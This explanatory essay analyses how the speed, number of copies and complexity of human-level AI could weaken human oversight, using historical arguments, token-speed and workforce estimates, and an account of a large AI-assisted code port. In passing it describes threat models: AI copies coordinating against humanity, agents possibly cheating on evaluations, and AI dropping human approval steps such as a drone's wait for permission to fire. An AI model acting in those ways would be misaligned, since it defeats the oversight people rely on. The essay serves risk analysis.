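# Scale, speed and complexity as sources of risk from human-level AI

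## What is the argument, and what counts as human-level AI?

Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI concerns superintelligence, meaning machines far more intelligent than any person. But an AI system no cleverer than a capable person could also be hard to control if it works many times faster than people, if its owner runs thousands or millions of copies of it, or if it forms part of a larger system that nobody fully understands. These properties (speed, scale and complexity) threaten oversight, which is the work of observing what AI systems do, judging it, and being able to intervene.

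Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that control can be inadequate even if AI doesn't surpass people in every kind of thinking, because more limited systems also become difficult to control once people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. They add that this falls well short of showing that moderately capable systems could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human influence. That larger conclusion needs its own evidence at every step.

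### Models, copies and agents

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training is the costly process that sets those numbers, and inference is running the model afterwards. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and the number of tokens it produces per second is a rough measure of how fast it works.

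A copy is one running instance of a model. All copies share the same parameters, so a developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as the available hardware allows. An agent is a model that uses software tools to complete a task through a series of actions, such as opening files, running programs and sending requests to other computers. Developers already run agents in large numbers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes an exercise in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest.

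Serial speed is how fast a single copy of an AI works through one line of thought or action, and throughput is the total output of all copies per unit of time. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates the difference with someone looking up a fact on the internet. A person who worked at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Extra copies help most with jobs that can be split into parts.

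### What "human-level" means

Human-level AI is an AI system that can do roughly the intellectual work a skilled person can do from a computer, without being far more intelligent than that person. The definition does not cover manual work. The blogger and philanthropy executive Holden Karnofsky uses a similar working definition in his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, where he imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do.

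Other authors define human-level AI differently. The philosopher David Chalmers sets a lower minimum and no maximum. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, uses the common term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for systems that can compete with people on almost all cognitive tasks, or at least on the most economically valuable ones.

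The date when AI reaches human level shifts by decades depending on the definition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites an October 2023 magazine article by AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, titled "Artificial general intelligence is already here". It also cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The survey used a more demanding definition than the article, and both are old for this field.

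Current AI systems reach human level on some tasks but not others. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level questions in chemistry, physics and biology, the best models of mid-2023 did barely better than random guessing. Since early 2025, Qureshi reports, many models have outperformed human experts on it, some by a large margin. She also cites a senior Google engineer who said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took an hour to produce a prototype of a system that the engineer's team had spent a year exploring ways to build. When Qureshi was writing, in February 2026, AI systems still could not reliably do most work that takes a person days or longer, though she noted that the list of such failings was shrinking.

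So one system can be well above human level at answering a question and below it at completing a project. Both make the system harder to supervise. Where its answers go beyond a reviewer's expertise, the reviewer may miss mistakes, and where it is unreliable, there are more mistakes to find. We can ask whether people are able to supervise the work they already give AI without first settling when it "reaches" human level.

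### The argument in premises

Chalmers recommends setting out speculative arguments as premises and a conclusion, because readers can then see exactly what an opponent has to deny and what the denial would cost. The argument from speed, scale and complexity has the same form each time, with one of the three properties in the place of X:

1. AI systems have property X, or soon will.
2. X weakens a named part of oversight: noticing a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, or correcting it.
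3. The loss is large enough to matter.
4. Nothing offsets the loss.

If all four premises hold, people have less control over these systems than they need, even though no single copy is more intelligent than the people overseeing it. In the second premise, "correction" means stopping, repairing or retraining a system after someone finds a fault in it.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. The first depends on measurements and forecasts. A model might turn out to be slower than advertised, or too expensive to run in large numbers.

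In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener compares an operator who cannot follow a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles may work well, but they send back no information about the position of his limbs, so he cannot stand up. An operator with a working off switch is in a similar position if he cannot tell when to press it. Oversight fails because he cannot notice problems, even though he could still correct them, so a better switch would not help him.

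The third premise concerns size. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability–control gap", G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). C_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. The gap widens if capability grows faster than control. They note that a widening gap does not prove control inadequate, since existing safeguards may have margin to spare, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula helps to organise the question but does not measure anything. The same ten-minute delay in noticing an error may be harmless in a system that sorts old photographs and ruinous in one that moves money.

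Critics often dispute the fourth premise, since overseers can use AI too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* accepts that in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, attacks and defences could both move at AI speed and keep pace with each other, and that AI could accelerate safety research. But it says that using AI reliably for oversight is an unsolved problem.

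There is some evidence that people who disagree about AI risk disagree about particular premises. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and compare optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about present facts. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, expected personal AI assistants to block manipulation by other AI systems much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, which amounts to denying the fourth premise. In a separate interview, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible, argued in effect that an existential failure allows no second attempt. Podcast guests are a selective group, and what they say on air may differ from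 their private reasons. Still, the pattern is a reason to look for evidence on each premise separately, since a speed measurement accepted by both sides would leave most of this dispute unresolved.

The four premises leave out a further condition, which is that weak oversight does damage only if something else goes wrong. The system may have a fault, a person may misuse it, or it may have a misaligned goal, meaning one that departs from what the developers intended. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output. He may go bankrupt from the stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His mistake is the instruction, and the speed of the machinery determines how many bottles the factory makes before he finds out. With a sensible instruction, the same speed would have made him money. Scale and complexity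 similarly enlarge the effects of a fault or hide it for longer.

### Where the idea comes from

Wiener's article, adapted from a lecture of December 1959, contains an early and nearly complete version of the speed argument. He was answering the common view that a machine must remain subject to the people who made it. He wrote that machines no more intelligent than people can still outdo them at tasks by acting faster and more precisely, and that the makers of a machine may not understand how it performed a task until long after it has finished. People could then criticize the machine in theory, but too late for the criticism to be useful. His evidence, slender by later standards, was that checkers programs could beat their own programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and learning. He concluded that human understanding of machines should develop in step with their performance.

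The better-known line of thought is about machines above human level. The statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, called it the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He had little interest in a machine that was only human-level. He agreed, at least on economic grounds, with a remark made on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building one when people could make human brains by having children. But he guessed that for double the cost the machine could be ultraintelligent.

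That view of the economics left out copying, which Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, considered in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He observed that training a very intelligent machine would be expensive but training the next one would cost very little, since the contents of memory can be transferred quickly from one machine to another. He thought that within about ten years of the first machine with near-human ability in science, there could be ten thousand duplicates, roughly matching the world's community of computer scientists.

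He then asked what would happen if the machines worked on making computers cheaper. Let c be the size of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, starting at 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let R be the rate of spending on new machines. Then:

- dc/dt = R·x: the community grows with spending, multiplied by what the spending buys.
- d(ln x)/dt = A·c: computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community.

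Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, which makes the price of computing halve every four years if the community stays at its original size. Combining the equations gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because growth depends on the square of c, the community becomes infinite after a finite time, about 11 years at the spending he thought reasonable (R = 0.1). He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and instead estimated growth of at least a hundredfold over those years. This growth depends on computing continuing to get cheaper, and he admitted that his evidence for that was past performance. He worried about how society would absorb the results, because a scientific community of that size might produce a century of inventions, from relativity and aeroplanes to fusion bombs and digital computers, in a single year.

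Chalmers retold this in 2010 as the "speed explosion", in which faster processors speed up the designers, who then produce the next processors sooner. If computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own working time, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. These intervals add up to four years, so the process ends by then, or earlier if physical limits intervene. Solomonoff's equations contain no separate term for how fast one machine thinks. Growth in them comes from adding machines as prices fall, and Chalmers notes that the 1985 article also discusses what might be called a "population explosion". Chalmers's more lasting contribution to the subject is to stipulate that speed and intelligence are independent, so that making a system faster without changing anything else does not make it more intelligent.

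Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses a different classification, with three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence, in the wording of EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance across many general domains vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 5*, the forms suit different tasks, but each could eventually be used to build the others.

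The word "superintelligence" can therefore mislead. Bostrom would call a human-level model that ran fast enough a speed superintelligence, while Chalmers would consider it no more intelligent than before. A large enough population of such models, well organised, could qualify as a collective superintelligence even if no member were exceptional. When people speak of the risks of "merely human-level" AI, they are describing the quality of one copy's thinking and leaving open its speed and the number of copies.

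Participants in the discussion under the reading-group guide disagreed about whether having more scientists produces much more progress. One claimed from his own counts that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. If so, the extra scientists added almost nothing. Others answered that earlier scientists had solved the easier problems, and one of them conceded that he knew of no data that would decide between the explanations. The dispute matters a good deal for what a population of AI systems could discover, but less for oversight, since someone has to check poor work as well as good.

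Karnofsky focused on the human-level case in 2022. He summarised the usual argument, in which a superintelligent system invents weapons or strategies beyond human reach, and then dropped its main assumption, superintelligence. He argued that AI systems with about the same abilities as people would still be dangerous, because they could come to outnumber people and command more resources. Like Solomonoff, he started from the gap between the cost of training a system and the cost of running it, from which he derived a population of several hundred million copies. He assumed that the copies would coordinate against humanity and said he was postponing the question of why they would.

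## How fast do AI systems work compared with people?

Karnofsky's case rests on how many copies of an AI there could be, which is separate from how fast each one works. How AI's speed compares with people's depends on what we time. Leading AI systems in 2026 generate words roughly ten times as fast as people think them. They complete many software tasks several times as fast as people do, though an agent may spend part of a task waiting for other software. People may then have to test, approve or build the result before it changes anything in the world, so faster AI can leave the length of a whole project almost unchanged.

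### Transistors and neurons

The largest claims about AI speed start from hardware. In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch writes that transistors, the tiny switches in computer chips, can fire about ten million times faster than human brain cells. He shows people a slow-motion video in which a crowd barely seems to move, then asks them to imagine AI making decisions ten million times faster than we do. At that ratio, one second for us would be 116 days for the AI. Critch had tried the argument on about 30 people, half of them with the video, and those who watched it seemed to spend much longer thinking of ways things could go wrong. This is evidence that the comparison is persuasive, but not that it is accurate. One reader calculated from the frame rates that the video slows events by only about 26 times.

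Another reader guessed that the ten million comes from dividing a chip's billion cycles per second by a neuron's hundred firings per second. Both numbers are reasonable, but one cycle or one firing is a very small part of a thought. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion arithmetic operations to generate a single token. Chips can perform many of these operations at once, but not all of them, because each layer of the model needs the output of the layer before and each new token depends on the previous ones. The chips also have to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, uses memory speed as the most direct measure of how fast a model can run.

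A model that generates 100 tokens per second spends a hundredth of a second on each one. In that time a chip goes through ten million cycles, the same number as Critch's factor. A person thinking at about eight tokens per second has time for around 12 firings of a neuron per token. The chip's steps are ten million times faster than the neuron's, but the model takes about 800,000 times as many per token, so it is about 12 times as fast as the person.

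Hardware speed still matters for simpler jobs. One of Critch's readers pointed out that an AI system can write a small program that runs at the speed of the chip, without having to do all its own thinking that fast. Similarly, flies can react faster than people with a far smaller nervous system. Another reader thought that ten million times human speed was very unlikely but a hundred times was quite plausible, and that most of Critch's argument would still hold at the lower speed.

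### Human thought in words per minute

Comparing a model's output with human thought requires an estimate of how fast people think. Epoch AI uses about 380 words per minute, reasoning that people think much more than they say or write. That is about 8 tokens per second, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dean equates 500 words per second with 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that people think at 10 words, or about 13 tokens, per second. A model that generates 100 tokens per second is therefore about 12 times as fast as a person by Epoch AI's estimate and about 7.5 times as fast by Dean's.

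Dean's figures are not entirely consistent. He also forecasts 300,000 copies running at around 20 times human speed, and gives their speed as 230 tokens per second each. This implies a human rate of 11.5 tokens per second, which puts the model that produces 100 tokens per second at about 9 times human speed. The discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty about whether words are the right unit. Someone picturing how two machine parts fit together may use no words. Epoch AI also warns that a token of human thought and a token of GPT-5's output may not be equivalent. It gives the example of translation, for which GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

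The best models of autumn 2026 run at about the speed used in these examples. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)* gives 97 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5.5 and 143 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the top two models in its intelligence ranking. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives 78 tokens per second for the August 2026 version of a large Chinese model. The last two columns of the table below compare these speeds with the two yardsticks.

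| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of 10 words per second | Multiple of 380 words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 6 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 7 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 143 | 11 | 17 |
| K2 Horizon | 1,067 | 80 | 126 |

K2 Horizon, from the Institute of Foundation Models, is one of the two fastest of the more than 250 models on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. It is much less capable than the Claude models. LLMBase lists it at about 30 points on the same intelligence index, against about 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. So existing hardware and software can already run some models at a hundred times human speed, but not yet the most capable ones.

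Developers can also charge more for faster models. In February 2026, Anthropic was charging six times its ordinary rate for a fast mode of its best model, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Such prices are high partly because making each copy faster means running fewer copies on the same chips.

### From tokens to finished tasks

A model that generates tokens quickly may still finish late if it needs a great many of them. Epoch AI looked at software tasks used by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and found that GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. At 100 tokens per second:

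- 100,000 tokens take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.
- 1 million tokens take 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours.

The model is therefore somewhere between 3.6 times faster and 2.8 times slower than the person. By Epoch AI's yardstick, a person gets through only about 30,000 tokens of thought in an hour, so GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 times as many. In general:

speed-up on a task = (AI tokens per second ÷ human tokens per second) × (human tokens per task ÷ AI tokens per task)

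The human yardstick cancels out of this formula, so the result for a task depends only on how long the person took, how many tokens the model used and how fast it produced them. This makes it more reliable than the comparison per token. But the formula leaves out any time the model spends waiting for tools, so it gives a minimum for the AI system's working time.

METR's experience falls near the faster end of the range. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes agents as "typically several times faster than humans" on tasks they complete successfully. Much of the gain comes from taking fewer actions, because an agent can often write a program in one go where a person would write it in stages, and it has less to look up. Many agents also write code faster. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary a great deal with the company running the model and the software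 around it.

Two features of this comparison favour the AI. It covers only the tasks that the agent got right, and a quick failure saves no time. The people METR hired for comparison were skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they were new to each project, as a freelance contractor would be. An employee who already knew the project would probably have finished sooner, which would reduce the agent's lead.

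METR's best-known measure, the "time horizon", describes the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can complete. The name causes some confusion, because the measure doesn't show how fast the agent works. A two-hour horizon means that an agent is expected to succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The agent may take much less time than that, or more.

Token counts have changed since GPT-5, and they differ widely between models of similar ability. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at their highest effort settings. Both scored 53 on its Intelligence Index, but Astra used an average of 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 78,000. At 100 tokens per second, Astra would take 4.5 minutes per task and Fable 13 minutes. Cutting token use to a third saves as much generation time as tripling chip speed, and a developer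 can do it without buying hardware.

The saving may come with some loss of quality. On a set of office tasks from 44 occupations, Astra took an average of 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also rated about 45 points lower on those tasks on the Elo scale, a chess rating system based on head-to-head results. Artificial Analysis does not claim that the shorter attempts caused the lower rating.

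OpenAI estimated working times for the same two models on OSWorld 2.0, a test in which AI operates a computer much as a person would. In its simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. These are a developer's figures for its own product, and they don't include a comparison with people. Still, 40 minutes is a long time for a machine that produces text ten times as fast as people think. OpenAI also updated the software its coding agents use to operate a computer. The update and the more efficient model together made tasks on another test finish 1.9 times as fast, so some of the delay must come from outside the model.

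### Porting Bun in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the most detailed public account of a large job done quickly by AI. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs, which Anthropic bought in December 2025. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. In May 2026, Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it into Rust, a language that prevents certain kinds of memory error. The job took 11 days, with one engineer supervising about 50 automated workflows, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner believes three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

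If Sumner is right, the work went about 33 times as fast as it would have by hand. This is one expert's estimate, since nobody did the same work by hand for comparison, and he works for the company that makes the model. But even if his estimate is several times too high, the difference is still large.

Hardly any of that difference came from the speed of a single copy. The project ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once, and together they produced 690 million output tokens before Sumner accepted the new code. If all 64 had run for the full 11 days, each would have averaged about 11 tokens per second, close to the human thinking speeds given above. Working hours support the same conclusion. Sixty-four copies running day and night for 11 days would work about 16,900 hours, while three engineers each working 2,000 hours a year would work 6,000 in a year. Sumner's log contains some quiet hours,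 so the copies' true total was probably lower, but they would have matched the engineers' hours by running a little over a third of the time.

So the port is good evidence of high throughput but poor evidence of high serial speed. The job was also unusually easy to divide, because Sumner could share out the 1,448 files to translate, and then about 16,000 errors to fix, among the copies. For each piece of work, one copy made the change, two looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. Bun also came with automatic tests containing about a million checks, so the copies didn't need to ask a person whether the new program worked. A project without such tests, or one where each decision depends on the last, would gain much less from 64 copies.

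Writing the code took only a small part of the 11 days. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the copies translated the whole program in about two days and spent about 12 hours fixing the errors that stopped it from compiling. At their fastest they wrote 1,300 lines a minute, though none of that code worked yet. Most of the remaining time was spent getting the tests to pass on six kinds of computer, with Windows last.

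Ordinary computing problems slowed the work throughout, and generating more tokens per second would not have solved them. Sumner had forgotten to pay for faster disk access, so a single slow search could freeze the disk for minutes. Some tests took more than a minute each. The machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Early on, copies sharing a folder interfered with one another's unsaved changes, and Sumner had to stop them and rewrite their instructions.

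Sumner accepted the new code on 14 May, but Anthropic first shipped it to users of Claude Code on 17 June. Those 34 days were roughly three times as long as the translation had taken. The work after 14 May included 11 rounds of security review and fixes for 19 known faults that the translation had introduced. When Sumner published his account on 8 July, the new version of Bun itself was available only as a preview.

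### Is "10–100x human speed" right?

The best-known estimate of AI speed comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. It describes a future "powerful AI" that can take in information and generate actions at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world or other software may slow it down. Elsewhere, Amodei writes that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than people and, in the same sentence, that they could take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He does not explain how these figures relate.

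The leading models of 2026 generate text at 6 to 17 times human speed in the table above, near the bottom of Amodei's range. The case is probably stronger for taking in information. In the Bun port, the copies read 5.9 billion tokens of new input, or 97 per second for each copy, again assuming 64 ran throughout. That is 7 to 12 times the human yardsticks, even though the time includes all the waiting. For finished tasks, METR's "several times faster" is below the range's minimum of ten times. The Bun port as a whole is well within the range at 33 times, but that speed came from many copies working around the clock, and Amodei lists the number of copies as a separate property.

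He was describing a system that did not yet exist, so a shortfall today doesn't prove him wrong. Dean forecasts that the copies doing research at a leading company will average 230 tokens per second in early 2027 and 430 by the end of that year, or between 17 and 51 times human speed. He assumes specialised chips and extremely rapid improvement in AI, and presents the scenario behind the forecast as uncertain. It therefore seems reasonable to expect each copy to work ten to a few tens of times faster than a person over the next few years. Reaching "hundreds of times" would require either far faster hardware for the best models or a sharp fall in the number of tokens they use.

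### Amdahl's law and the rest of the job

Even a very fast worker can't finish a job before its slow parts are done. Computer engineers express this with Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction f of a job's original time goes on work that AI can speed up, and AI makes that work s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a job takes ten hours: nine for thinking and writing, and one for running tests. If AI does the thinking and writing 50 times as fast, those nine hours shrink to about 11 minutes, but the tests still take an hour. The whole job now takes about 71 minutes, so it is only about 8.5 times as fast. The next table gives the result for other values, including Critch's ten million.

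| Share of the job that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 50 times as fast | 10 million times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 100 |

If AI can speed up only half of a job, it hardly matters whether it thinks 10 times or 10 million times as fast as a person. Once the AI is fast, raising the share of the job it can speed up from 90% to 99% matters a great deal. Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the job stays the same, which is often too pessimistic. METR's agents save time partly by skipping steps, and a team may reorganise its work so that fewer steps have to wait. An agent can also start another task while it waits, which raises its total output but doesn't finish the first task any sooner.

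Agents also spend part of their time waiting for software to run. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* measures the time from the start of a task to the end, because a user has to wait for the whole process and not just for the model. A test that takes a minute still takes a minute when an agent runs it, unless someone buys a faster computer or rewrites the test.

To evaluate one model, METR runs an agent about 1,000 times on its tasks. In theory the runs need about a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and several people review the runs in which the agent may have cheated. If the runs take one day, an infinitely fast agent would speed up a one-week evaluation by a factor of only 1.17 and a two-week evaluation by 1.08. These evaluations are a form of AI oversight, and faster AI leaves most of the process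 as slow as before.

In research, experiments take up much of the remaining time. Dean expects that in late 2027 a leading AI company will spend 35% of its computing power on experiments and only 6% on running the AI researchers who design them. He doesn't expect the 6% share to rise, because the company would already have more research labour than its experiments could use. An AI researcher may think of a new training method in minutes and then wait days for the training run that tests it. Faster chips would shorten that wait, while faster thinking would help only by letting the researcher choose better experiments.

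Physical processes are even harder to speed up. One of Critch's readers gave the example of a military drone that normally waits for a human operator's permission to fire. An AI in full control could remove that wait, but the drone would fly no faster. The energy needed to move something rises with the square of its speed, so moving it 100 times as fast would take at least 10,000 times the energy. Critch replied to such objections that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger but makes a big difference in many scenarios. That claim seems right for activities that happen mostly inside computers, such as breaking into a network or moving money, but weaker for those that require factories.

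The rest of the delay comes from people, who read reports, answer questions, give permission and sign contracts at the speed they always have. Organisations are also slow to adopt new tools. A fast AI can get around some of this by talking to thousands of people at once, as another of Critch's readers suggested, although each person still takes just as long to reply. It can also use the pauses to check facts and consider its next sentence from several angles without the person noticing a delay.

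For the same reason, companies have a motive to remove people from the process. Once AI has done its part of a job in minutes, the wait for human approval may be the largest delay left. If the remaining hour in the ten-hour job above were a person's review instead of a set of tests, dropping it would cut the total from 71 minutes to 11. The faster the AI becomes, the larger the share of the total time a company can save by leaving out human review. A reader of Critch's post argued that those who hand more decisions to AI will have an advantage over those who keep people involved.

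## How many copies of one AI system can run at once?

The more AI workers a company has, the more tempted it is to leave people out, and it can have a great many. By one widely used estimate, OpenAI's hardware in late 2025 could do about as much work as 7 million people, on the tasks its models could do. The true figure could be more than ten times higher or lower. Companies run far fewer agents on their own projects. Anthropic, for example, reports running about 30,000 at a time.

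### Why training costs more than running

Training a model involves processing trillions of tokens of text and repeatedly updating the model's parameters. Running the finished model takes much less computation. Each new token requires about two arithmetic operations per active parameter (a parameter the model uses for that token).

According to Epoch AI, developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, but each running instance needs only a few dozen. A company that trained its model on 30,000 GPUs could therefore run about 1,000 instances if each used 30. The number of copies is larger still, because each instance can handle many separate conversations or tasks at once. Each conversation or task counts as a copy here because it follows its own line of work, even though it shares chips with others.

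Developers can also shift costs between training and running. They can train a small model for longer than usual, so that it performs like a larger one but costs less to run. Or they can save on training and let the model write out long reasoning before it answers, which ties up more hardware per task. Epoch AI describes the trade with a simple formula:

output ∝ I × T^c

Here I is the computing power used to run the model, T is the computing power used to train it, and c measures how well one substitutes for the other. Epoch AI earlier estimated c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, a company with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies, and each copy can also be twice as efficient, so output rises fourfold. Extra training can reduce the computing power needed to run the model only within limits, often a few factors of ten. Within those limits, a company that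 wants a very large workforce can plan for one when it decides how to train the model.

### Karnofsky's several hundred million

Karnofsky's estimate, in his Cold Takes essay of 2022, comes from a single division. He assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10^30 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second:

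10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The result is an amount of work, and to turn it into a number of copies we need to know how long training took. If it took a year, the same hardware could run about 300 million copies at once, which is how Karnofsky reached "several hundred million". If it took three months, the hardware must have been four times as powerful and could run more than a billion copies. Karnofsky notes that his figure is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and about 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

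Karnofsky took his inputs from "biological anchors", a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, as a single system trained in one enormous run, and that its owner would then use the equivalent of all the training hardware to run copies. He also assumed that running a copy would take a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, and that training would take about ten times what the report expected to be available in 2036. Both of these assumptions increase the number of copies, but he notes that the report's central assumptions together would have given an even higher number.

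Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 operations per second for running one copy is still within the range implied by estimates for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so a copy that generates 100 tokens per second needs 1 to 6 × 10^13 operations per second. Chips running AI models use only about 5 to 30% of their capacity for useful arithmetic, so the hardware behind that copy would need a capacity of about 3 × 10^13 to 1.2 × 10^15 operations per second.

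Karnofsky's training figure looks too large for the next few years. Dean forecast that the biggest training runs would reach about 2 × 10^28 FLOP by early 2027, one-fiftieth of that figure. If a run of that size produced human-level AI, Karnofsky's division would give about 6 million years of work instead of 300 million. So if human-level AI arrives earlier, fewer copies can run at first, because less hardware is left over from training.

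The idea that a single system would arrive in one step has held up least well. AI abilities have improved unevenly, across many models from several companies, and the companies keep training new models while they run the old ones. This ongoing training doesn't much reduce the number of copies that can run at once, because developers now have large amounts of hardware for serving customers and can run millions of copies without waiting for a training run to finish.

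### Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could already deploy. It first used two methods to calculate how many tokens OpenAI's models generate each day.

The first estimate was based on hardware. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip that analysts use as a unit, available for running models. These could perform about 10^25 operations a day, enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The second was based on usage. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day, which comes to 16 trillion tokens at an average of 4,000 per message. Other companies' software, which connects to the models directly, might add another 4 trillion, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens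 in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day, which suggests the combined estimate is about the right size.

Epoch AI then converted the tokens into human work, again in two ways:

- At 240,000 tokens for an eight-hour day of human thought, 19 trillion tokens equal the work of about 80 million people.
- By the software tasks that METR uses, GPT-5 needs 800,000 to 8 million tokens to match a person's eight-hour day. This gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

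Epoch AI wasn't sure which conversion to trust, so it combined them. The median was 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate is too uncertain to show whether the digital workforce would be the size of a large city's or about as large as the population of the United States.

These workers are units of output, so their number differs from the number of copies. A copy that generates 100 tokens per second all day and night produces 8.6 million tokens, which equals the output of 36 people by the thinking-speed yardstick. About 2.2 million such copies would produce 19 trillion tokens a day. Multiplying the number of digital workers by AI's higher speed would therefore count the speed twice.

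A count based on the brain gives a much lower number. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, or 8.6 × 10^19 per day, OpenAI's 10^25 operations per day would support only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI calls this around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, though it is only about 70 times smaller than the median of 7 million. The two methods give different results because GPT-5 uses so few operations per token. At the speed of human thought, about 8 tokens per second, it would need roughly 1 to 5 trillion operations per second, hundreds of times fewer than the brain is assumed to use.

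The better count depends on whether a GPT-5 token does as much as the equivalent amount of human thinking. If future human-level systems need as much computing as a brain, the token-based counts are far too high. But nobody knows how many operations the brain performs, and the token-based counts at least come from systems that already do useful work.

### Estimates and hardware in 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) claims that a leading developer's existing hardware could support the equivalent of "at least millions of top human researchers". Today's companies employ thousands of researchers. The claim assumes that AI has reached expert level in AI research and costs about as much to run as current systems.

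The estimate follows Epoch AI's method. It divides OpenAI's capacity, taken as 10^13 tokens a day to the nearest factor of ten, by the number of tokens needed for a researcher's working day. That number is set at 500,000, the average that models generated during runs of up to eight hours on a test of AI research skills. The result is 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million after allowing for a factor of ten in both directions.

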